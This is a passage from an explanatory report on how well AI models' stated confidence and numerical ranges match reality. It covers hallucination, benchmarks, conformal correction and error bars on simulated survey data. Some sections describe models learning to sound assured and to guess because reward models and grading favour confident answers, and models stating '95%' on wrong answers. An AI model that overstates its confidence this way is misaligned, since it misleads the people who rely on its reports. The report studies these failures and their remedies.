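Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give one example where sampling would work and one where it wouldn't. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. From that disagreement, a user could correctly infer that the model was guessing. When they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. One of those wrong answers must have come up at least five times, so sampling would have given it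 a confidence of at least 50%.

The two mistakes have different causes. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it produces scattered guesses. The letter-counting mistake probably comes from the model processing text as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of individual letters, which it does on every attempt. (DeepSeek's reasoning model, which spelled the word out first, counted correctly.) In the terms used earlier for surveys, comparing samples can reveal random error but not systematic error. Asking a hundred times would only give a more precise measure of how often the model says 2 or 3.

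If the training text links the Stockholm charge to 2006, all ten samples may give 2006. The token probabilities for 2006 would also be high, the model would probably rate that answer as true, and it might well write "95%". Agreement among several methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 2006 is wrong, the official can find out only from information outside the model, such as the city's records or a history of checked answers to similar questions.

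### Confidence in the model's own answers

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They used six models that anyone can download, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the assistant (the model itself). The researchers placed an answer, such as "B", in either the assistant's or the user's part, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options of every question, so a model's "own" answer in this experiment is any option placed in the assistant's part, including options the model would not have chosen.

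These are the averages for the six models (lower is better for both scores):

| How the model gave its confidence | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer | Brier score, own answer | Brier score, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. For the models' own answers, they added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. For the user's answers, the totals were about 135% to 243%, which is closer to 100% but still too high.

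As a remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as something the user wrote and then asking for a confidence. This takes one more request and no retraining. The improvement is large, but the initial performance is very poor. Stating 25% for every option would give a Brier score of 0.1875 on this test, and only the phrases beat that, by a small margin.

Part of the improvement would also occur even if the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three of the four options are wrong, so anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence across the board will improve both scores. The researchers found that confidence depended little on whether the answer was correct. For percentages and phrases, the two prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for some of the gap.

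The effect also appears outside multiple choice. On maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options, average ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher when the answer was labelled as the assistant's. The increase varied a lot between models, and the larger Qwen3 model showed almost no difference on the maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, had an ECE 0.08 to 0.11 higher for its own answers on MMLU.

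The direction of this gap is perhaps surprising, because chat models also tend to agree with their users (*sycophancy*), which would raise confidence in the user's answers instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret their result as a kind of self-consistency. Text in the assistant's part of a conversation is normally text that the model found probable, so its presence there works as evidence that the answer is right, although it was not evidence in this experiment.

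### Why chat models are overconfident

A chat model starts out as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Further training turns it into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the token probabilities of their six models to measure calibration before and after this further training. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and reached 0.22 when they also used the chat format. Accuracy improved by about 5 points over the same steps. In 2023, OpenAI had reported a similar pattern for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

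Base models are well calibrated because their training uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues show that if a base model's high probabilities were too high as a group, scaling them all down would improve its score, so training tends to remove such errors. In a multiple-choice test, the next token is the answer's letter, so good text predictions give good probabilities for the answers.

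This doesn't extend to percentages that a base model writes out. Those were poorly calibrated to begin with, and further training made them worse. The six base models had an average ECE of 0.39 when asked for a percentage, compared with 0.61 for the finished chat models judging their own answers.

One proposed cause is preference training. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly. If people tend to choose the more assured response, especially when they can't check the facts, the chat model learns to sound assured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research that found reward models often gave higher scores to high-confidence responses, whether or not they were correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025)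 adds that rewarding length and confidence pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. Another suggested mechanism is that training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and reduces the probability of alternatives that might be right.

Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to answer everything. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

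"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests announce a confidence target, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know". The paper recommends making this change in the main tests that developers compete on, because a model could do well on a separate test of honesty and still do badly on all the others.

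The grading argument explains convincingly why models guess. It explains less fully why a model that has guessed then writes "95%", because most of these tests never ask for a percentage. When training rewards only right answers, the stated percentage has no effect on the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a model in this ordinary way, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. It got 63% of questions right, but its stated confidence was badly calibrated. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly what they would have been if it had stated 100% every time.

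### Training with a scoring rule

One way to fix a reward that ignores stated confidence is to score the confidence too. Damani and colleagues had the model give an answer and a percentage. They gave one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier penalty for the percentage. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

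One might worry that the model would learn to give hopeless answers with 0% confidence, since these are perfectly calibrated. The algebra rules this out. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

The model earns the highest expected reward, q², by stating p = q. That reward is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should also pick the best answer it can find.

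Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even when the model states 50% confidence. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would have a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Rewarding calibration alone, as some earlier work did, has the same flaw.

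The researchers tried their reward on a small model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B. They used questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. These were the results on new questions of the same kind, and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
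|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward including the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on maths problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests that prompting is a weak substitute for training, at least in a model of this size.

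An ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is still poor. A user who sees 80% on a kind of question the model wasn't trained on can't assume that the model is right close to 80% of the time. When the researchers sampled several answers to one such question, the model's confidences in the conflicting answers still often added up to more than 100%.

On familiar questions, the trained model also looks better on calibration than on discrimination. Its Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.235 or so it would have scored by stating 62% for every answer. So its stated confidence matched how often it was right overall, but only modestly separated right answers from wrong ones.

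The method also needs questions with answers that a computer can check, such as maths or factual questions, rather than questions like whether a road toll is good policy. The extra reasoning about uncertainty made responses nearly three times as long, although a version without it still achieved an ECE of 0.09.

### Calibration of recent frontier models

The best models of 2026 do considerably better than the small ones in these experiments. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions fall into four categories: physical puzzles, exact calculations, recall of a specific word from a book, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models answered each question three times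 and stated their confidence as a percentage.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so not every current model overstates its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored much worse, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence.

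More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort.

The researchers describe a low Brier score as good calibration, but higher accuracy can also lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did. The comparison covers one person and 200 questions, half of them of kinds chosen to be hard or impossible to answer from knowledge, so the exact figures may not mean much for ordinary use.

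Developers publish little information about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports and *system cards* (developers' documents on a model's abilities and risks) for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each release, the developer reported results on dozens of tests but did not report calibration. The researchers argue that the omission is mostly habit, because existing tests already check whether answers are right and developers would only have to record the model's confidence in each answer.

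Some developers report how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that, on factual questions without internet access, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. In a similar test on questions about 41 subjects, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones.

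Declining to answer is a coarse form of stated confidence, with a single cut-off set by the developer's training. These results can show whether that cut-off moved between two models, but an official can't use them to determine whether an answer that a model labels "90%" has a 90% chance of being right.

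## How often the intervals that AI models give contain the truth

A model can state its uncertainty about a numerical answer as a range. In most tests published in 2025 and 2026, these ranges contained the true value far less often than they should have. Some of the newest models did much better, at least on one kind of forecast.

People give ranges that are too narrow too, so a model could match human performance and still be badly overconfident. In research published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, but the ranges missed it 42% of the time. In a 1997 study by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, 95% ranges contained the truth in 43% of cases and needed widening by a median factor of 17. This may be partly because people prefer a narrow, informative range to a wide one that is more likely to contain the truth.

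### Rough estimates

FermiEval, a rough-estimation test by Epstein and colleagues, takes its 500 questions from Science Olympiad, a US school competition. One question is how many pounds of ants there are on Earth, and the answer in the key is 10¹¹. The model gives its range as two whole-number exponents of ten, so "10 and 12" means ten billion to a trillion pounds.

The researchers tried three small, cheap models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher level hardly helped. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a prediction that the next part explains:

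| Level requested | Coverage of the ranges it wrote | Coverage that a "perception tunnel" of 65% predicts | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model for a single power of ten and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then collected the most likely numbers until their total probability passed the requested level. The resulting ranges contained the answer much more often than the ranges the model wrote, so the token probabilities reflected considerable uncertainty that the written ranges left out.

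The token-based ranges contained the truth more often, but they were also wider. On the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, they did better than the written ranges at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at 90%. The researchers could test this method only on GPT-4o-mini, because the other vendors didn't return enough token probabilities.

### The "perception tunnel"

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge supports a range of possible answers, some more likely than others, but that on each attempt the model uses only one continuous slice of that range as if it were the whole. In their account, the slice always holds the same share of the total probability, which they call β, but its position is random.

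A model's own reasoning may be one reason its intervals are too narrow. To estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, a model has to choose figures for the area of the state and the size of the coin. Once it has written those down, its range may reflect only the remaining uncertainty, even though another attempt would have started from different figures.

If the slice is 65% of the full spread (β = 65%) and the full spread is accurate, a 99% range covers 99% of the slice, or 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the spread. A 90% range covers 59% of the spread. Coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever level the user requests.

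GPT-4o-mini's figures are close to these predictions, given that each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. But a simpler explanation fits at least as well. The model may give much the same range whatever confidence level the user asks for, in which case coverage wouldn't rise at all. The data are too imprecise to distinguish no rise from a rise of 5 or 6 points.

A sharper test would be to ask the same question many times. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis is right, the repeated ranges contain enough information to recover the correct one. Suppose β is 60% and the user asks for 90% ranges. The slice can start anywhere from the bottom of the spread to its 40th percentile. The model puts the lower end of its range 5% of the way into the slice, which is 3 percentiles above the slice's start. Over many attempts, the lower ends scatter evenly between the 3rd and 43rd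 percentiles. Five percent of them fall below 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5, the 5th percentile of the spread, which is where a correct 90% range should begin. The same calculation works for the upper ends.

The researchers did not run this experiment, and they dropped a similar method because it needed too many samples. Either result would be informative. If a model gives nearly the same narrow range on every attempt, much as DeepSeek-V3 repeated the same wrong letter counts, a randomly placed slice can't be the cause, and asking again won't help.

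The theorem also assumes that the full spread is accurate. If a model's knowledge is skewed, combining many slices only reconstructs the skewed spread.

### Population statistics

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to what the city official wants to know than those about pennies and ants, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. They calculated 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs from raw data, so that a model was unlikely to have seen the exact figures in print. They then asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for an estimate and a 95% range.

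The ranges contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Bigger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning had no consistent effect on how often the ranges contained the true figure, although it made them somewhat wider relative to the estimates.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall. The prompt about conscientious Germans used the phrase "a 95% confidence interval", which could reasonably mean either the model's uncertainty about its guess or the margin of error that a large survey would report, which covers only sampling error. The same ambiguity arises when a user asks a chatbot for a confidence interval.

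Some of the ranges were also centred on the wrong values. On questions about percentages in a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was about 40%. The models were good at recognising rare conditions as rare, but tended to give low figures for common ones too. This is a systematic error in the sense used earlier, and ranges around such estimates would have to be very wide to include the true values.

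An earlier test had more mixed results. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 statistics from the same US health survey, a database of company finance and a set of job listings. Each model had to give a full probability distribution, such as a bell curve with a stated centre and width. The researchers told the models to describe their uncertainty about the average and ignore variation among individuals.

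If bell curves are accurate, about 95% of true values lie within two standard deviations of the centre. For company finance, even the best models' distributions had only 80% of the true values within three standard deviations. The models were also overconfident about health, but they were underconfident about the job market, where their distributions were too wide. The models, which included GPT-4o and o4-mini, were also older than the ones Hobor and colleagues tested.

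Renda and colleagues also checked whether wider distributions went with larger errors. They did for health statistics, but not reliably for jobs or company finance, so users couldn't assume that a narrow range on those subjects meant a more accurate estimate. The estimates were about as informative as five observations from the real population.

### Ranges that agents calculate from data

A model is at a disadvantage when it has to guess a statistic from memory. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) instead tested AI agents that had data and could run code. The agents had to estimate causal effects, meaning how much changing one thing would change another, such as how much irrigating a field increases soil erosion.

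Nobody can observe the true effect in real data, because the same field can't be both irrigated and unirrigated at the same moment. The researchers therefore built simulated cases. For each one, a program draws up a network of causes, writes equations for it and generates a table of data, and a language model turns the network into a story about farmers or patients. The agent receives the story and the data but not the equations, which the grader uses to calculate the true effect.

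Many of the data sets are deliberately messy. They contain several noisy measurements in place of an important variable. The agent gets the variable's exact values for only a small subset of rows, which it can use to work out how the measurements relate to the true values.

Twelve agents took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a "hard" exam of 200, three times each. They included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models with downloadable weights. On both exams, every agent's 95% ranges for average effects contained the truth less than 95% of the time. Of the 2,231 ranges for effects of any kind, 39% contained the truth (56% on the realistic exam and 37% on the hard one).

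GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the truth 46% of the time. GLM 5.3 had the best coverage of the twelve models, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the worst. On the hard exam, Astra was the best at deciding whether the data could answer a question, and it always returned a valid answer, but it ranked fourth overall because its ranges were poor.

These rankings are based on few tasks. In each run, only 7 tasks on the realistic exam and 34 on the hard one asked for a range around an average effect. A model whose true coverage was 50% could easily give ranges that contain the truth on anywhere from two to five of the seven. With 34 tasks, the standard error is almost 9 points. The three repeat runs add less information than they seem to, because an agent that got a numerical answer badly wrong once got the same task wrong in all three runs about half the time. The exams therefore can't reliably separate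 models whose coverage differs by 10 points, but the shortfall from 95% is far too large to be due to chance.

Leban and colleagues found that 72% of the ranges that missed the true effect were centred acceptably close to it but were too narrow. Half of these would have included the true effect if they had been 2.7 times as wide. The widening needed varied by model, from 1.8 times for GLM 5.3 to between 6 and 8 times for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B. In nearly all the other misses, the estimate itself was badly off.

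"Centred acceptably close" is a generous standard when effects are small. In one task the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013, and described the effect as "essentially null". The benchmark counts this as an acceptable estimate with an error of 0.09, because it divides the error by one plus the size of the effect. A range 3.4 times as wide would have included the true value. But a reader of the original answer would have concluded that there was probably no effect, which is a more serious mistake than trusting a range that is slightly too narrow.

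The cause here probably differs from the one in FermiEval, because the agents calculated most of their ranges. In the eight leading models' failed numerical answers, 95% of the final scripts used a textbook formula or a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the data to see how much the result varies. Successful answers used these methods about as often and used similar formulas for the effect itself.

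With clean data, 79% of the ranges contained the truth, compared with 29% for the noisiest measurements. Every miss on clean data was of the "too narrow" kind. A likely explanation for the drop is that many agents reconstructed the hidden variable from its noisy measurements and then calculated a range as if the reconstruction were exact. Bootstrapping only the last step would miss any error from the reconstruction. On the noisiest data, the ranges that contained the truth were typically about 70% wider than those that missed it.

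Leban and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier tests of models' ranges. It agrees with those of Epstein and Hobor, but not with that of Renda and colleagues, where the distributions for the job market were too wide.

### Forecasts of business changes

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, November 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. The researchers built a simulator from historical call records and used it to create 14 fictional banks. Each model read 26 weeks of management reports about a bank, then forecast how each change to its call centre would affect measures such as waiting times and costs, with an 80% range. The changes included adding an AI voice agent and cutting two members of staff.

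The leading forecasters' ranges contained the simulated effect 80% to 100% of the time, so they were, if anything, too wide. Ranges from the smaller models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained only 11% to 50% of the effects.

Although coverage was good, the forecasts misjudged the size of some simulated effects. All the models correctly predicted that a voice agent would lead more customers to call back, but they put the increase at around 0.5 percentage points when the simulated figure was 0.1. They also overestimated, by a factor of 5 to 27, how much waiting time a call-back service would save. However, the simulator's figures for AI tools are partly assumptions, so a forecast that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about real call centres.

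The researchers also tested twelve models on 33 real changes at organisations, disguising the names, dates and quantities. Models whose ranges often contained the simulated effects tended to do well on the real changes too, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This suggests that some models are generally better than others at judging how wrong they might be, but it doesn't show that any model's 80% ranges contained the true effect 80% of the time on the real changes.

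GPT-6 Astra had the best forecasts in this test, yet its ranges in CausalDS contained the truth less than half the time. The two tests differed in confidence level (80% and 95%) and subject matter, but they also required different ways of producing a range. The bank reports contained no record of the changes' effects, so Astra had to judge how far off it might be. When agents had a table of data, they generally used a standard formula that covered only some of the possible errors. A calculated range is therefore not always safer than a strong model's judgment.

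The results also limit how widely the perception tunnel can apply. If a model always accounted for only 65% of the possibilities, its 80% ranges would contain the truth about 52% of the time. The leading forecasters did far better than that, so on these questions they either accounted for nearly all the possibilities or somehow adjusted for the ones they missed.

### Correcting ranges with past misses

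If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a developer can measure the shortfall and widen the next range to match. Split conformal prediction, as described earlier, puts a range around a single predicted number, but Epstein and colleagues use a version that starts from the range a model has already given.

Suppose a developer has 99 past toll votes with known results, and a 90% range from the model for each. The correction works like this:

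1. Score each past range by how far the result fell outside it. If the model said 50% to 54% and the vote was 57%, the score is 3. If the result fell inside, the score is negative and measures the distance to the nearer end, so a vote of 52.5% scores −1.5.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the level by the number of cases plus one, rounding up if necessary: 0.90 × 100 = 90. Take the 90th score.
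4. Move both ends of the new range outwards by that amount.

If the 90th score is 2.4, a new range of 53% to 57% becomes 50.6% to 59.4%, and the official can be less confident of a majority. If the model's ranges had been too wide, like some of those in RehearsalBench, the 90th score would be negative and the correction would shrink them.

The earlier ranking argument also applies to these scores. If the new vote is of the same sort as the past ones, its score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100, and whenever it is, the corrected range contains the result.

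A higher level needs more past cases. With 99 past cases, the developer sets a 99% range using the score numbered 0.99 × 100 = 99, which is the largest. With only 98, the calculation gives 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, but there is no 99th score. The new case then has a 1 in 99 chance of being worse than every past case, slightly more than the 1% that a 99% range may miss, so only an infinitely wide range would be certain to meet the guarantee. The minimum is therefore 99 past cases for a 99% range, 19 for a 95% range and 9 for a 90% range.

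Barely meeting the minimum also causes a problem, because the worst recorded miss then sets the width of every future range. One outlier, or one mistake in the answer key, could make all the ranges too wide to be useful.

For FermiEval, the researchers had a separate set of 500 questions from which to learn the correction. It brought all three models' coverage close to the requested level. Their average interval scores, where lower is better, also improved:

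| Level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The paper's abstract gives the last reduction as 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone. The gain is largest at 99% because the interval score multiplies the size of each miss by 200 at that level, compared with 20 at 90%.

The scores also show that a correction can do little for poor estimates. The test included only questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so a range covering that entire span would always contain the answer, tell the reader nothing, and score 200. The models' original 99% ranges scored worse than this. The corrected ranges scored 118.8, which is better, but a range spanning about 119 powers of ten would get the same score if it always contained the answer. The correction makes a range reflect the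 model's record, and the official may then find the range too wide to use.

Hobor and colleagues corrected their models' ranges by multiplying instead of adding. They divided each past error by the width of the model's range, took the ranked cutoff, and made each new range extend that many of its original widths on either side of the estimate. This preserves the model's information about which questions are harder, because a range twice as wide as another stays twice as wide. The method makes sense only if the widths are informative, and Renda and colleagues found that whether they are varies by subject.

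Coverage rose to nearly 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The cutoffs were typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as a two- to fivefold expansion. But under their formula, the new range extends that many times the old range's full width on each side of the estimate, so it would be 4 to 10 times as wide. With a cutoff of 2, for example, a range of 40% to 50% around an estimate of 45% would become 25% to 65%.

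They recommend collecting at least 15 past cases for each model and subject. The ranking rule requires at least 19 for a 95% range, so 15 is too few. Their corrections used at most 30 cases each, and even with 30, the cutoff for a 95% range is the largest past error.

### When past misses are a poor guide

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition described earlier. A developer can violate it without noticing by measuring misses on easy questions and then applying the correction to hard ones. Replacing the model also violates it, because the correction was calculated from the old model's misses. Vendors release new versions every few months.

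In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) forecast the ratings of 50 AI agents a day ahead. Each rating combined test results, popularity, online comments and software activity, and the researchers updated it every hour. They used the errors in past forecasts to build 80% ranges. Overall, 81% of the ranges contained the later rating, close to the intended 80%.

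A new release could change an agent's rating more abruptly than its recent history suggested. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, fixed-width ranges contained the actual rating less often. The list of past misses came from a period when ratings changed less, so the ranking argument no longer applied to the new ratings.

Gao and colleagues also tried *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the ranges after every result. It keeps a target miss rate, which starts at 20% for an 80% range. With a step size of 0.05, for example, a miss lowers the target by 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percentage points, which makes the next range wider. A hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 point, which makes the next range narrower. One miss therefore cancels out four hits, so the target settles only when about one range in five misses.

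After the Windsurf release, this method widened the ranges by 35% within six hours, and they returned to normal over the next two days. In quiet periods they were 8% wider than the ordinary conformal ranges, which seems a small drawback. However, the method works only if results arrive soon after the predictions. Ratings arrived every hour, but a city might go years between toll votes, and by then the model would have changed as well.

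For causal effects, there may be no past misses to learn from. CausalDS can grade estimates against the true effects because the researchers wrote the equations. An agency analysing real traffic data never learns the true effect of its toll, so it can't record how far an estimate missed. It could measure an agent's misses on simulated data, but it would have to assume that real data are no harder than the simulation. Past randomised experiments are a better source if there are enough of them, although their results also have error bars.

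Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average, partly because coverage depends on which past cases a developer happens to have. With 99 past cases and a 90% level, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, so one developer's corrected ranges might cover 87% of new cases and another's 93%. More past cases reduce this variation.

More data alone won't fix differences in coverage between groups. Gao and colleagues report that their 80% ranges averaged 80.4% coverage across all 50 agents, but only 64.6% for the 15 agents on which online sources disagreed most. These figures don't quite fit together, because they also report about 80% for the other 35 agents, which would make the overall average roughly 75%. Still, one would expect lower coverage for the 15 agents, because a single cutoff for all agents is too small for those whose ratings vary widely.

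The researchers then sorted the agents into a stable and a volatile group and ranked each group's past misses separately. Coverage for the volatile agents rose to 80.4%, with ranges that were 22% wider on average. An official in a large city could likewise ask for a cutoff based only on votes in large cities. But each group needs enough past cases of its own, and with fewer than 19 large cities on record, the developer couldn't offer a finite 95% range with this guarantee.

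## Error bars computed from data that an AI generated

The textbook formula for a margin of error leaves out systematic error. When an AI generated the data, a correctly calculated error bar can therefore be tiny and still understate the true error.

Suppose half of the city's commuters would accept the toll, but the simulated respondents say yes 55% of the time, a systematic error of 5 percentage points.

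With 100 simulated respondents, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 10. The interval contains the true value of 50% if the estimate is no higher than about 60%, which happens 83% of the time. Increasing the sample to 10,000 simulated respondents reduces the standard error to half a point. The interval then practically never contains 50%, because the estimate would have to be 51% or lower, which is eight standard errors below 55%.

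The coverage depends only on the systematic error divided by the standard error. If that ratio is d, the coverage of a 95% interval is

Φ(1.96 − d) − Φ(−1.96 − d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. For the toll this gives:

| Simulated respondents | Reported margin | Systematic error ÷ standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.5 points | 0.5 | 92% |
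| 100 | 9.8 points | 1 | 83% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 2 | 48% |
| 900 | 3.3 points | 3 | 15% |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 4 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 10 | practically 0 |

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) show that any systematic error keeps coverage below 95%, whatever the sample size. The shortfall is minor when the sample is small, because the random error is then much larger than the systematic error. But the official needs some real answers to work out the ratio between the two errors, and can't do it from the simulated answers alone.

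### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Two very large US surveys had the same problem with real respondents. The Delphi–Facebook survey asked about 250,000 Facebook users a week whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey asked about 75,000 people every two weeks. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared the answers with the official count of first doses. By May 2021, Delphi–Facebook was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse was 14 points too high. A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round, but its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

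Delphi–Facebook's standard error was roughly a tenth of a point, so its estimate was off by more than 100 standard errors. Bradley and colleagues break such an error down exactly:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The term ρ is the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey. With 250,000 answers from about 255 million adults, the square root is about 32. A correlation of just 0.01 therefore produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points.

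A random sample of 10 people would also typically be off by about 16 points. By this reasoning, Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10.

Delphi–Facebook weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education or race, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. That can't be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse did weight by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Simulated respondents have a similar limit. A developer can make their profiles representative by matching age, education and politics to the city's population, but the model may still give the wrong answers for each profile.

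### How many people a model is worth

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the number of simulated respondents small enough that the ordinary error bar is wide enough to be honest. To find that number, they use past questions that real people have answered:

1. Have the model simulate many answers to each past question.
2. For each possible number k, calculate an interval from the first k simulated answers to each question.
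3. Count how often the real average falls outside the interval.
4. Choose the largest k for which the miss rate is at most 2.5%, and is also at most 2.5% for every smaller number.

The limit for a 95% interval has to be lower than 5% because the real averages come from samples and have errors of their own. When an interval misses the true value, the sample average has only about an even chance of being farther from the interval than the true value is, so the count may catch only half of the misses. The researchers also widen every interval by a fixed factor, since an interval of the standard width can't reach 95% coverage once there is any systematic error.

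After adjusting k for the widening, they interpret it as the number of real people the model is equivalent to. They compare the model to a call centre with that many people, one of whom is picked at random to answer each call. Someone who called 10,000 times would keep hearing from the same few people.

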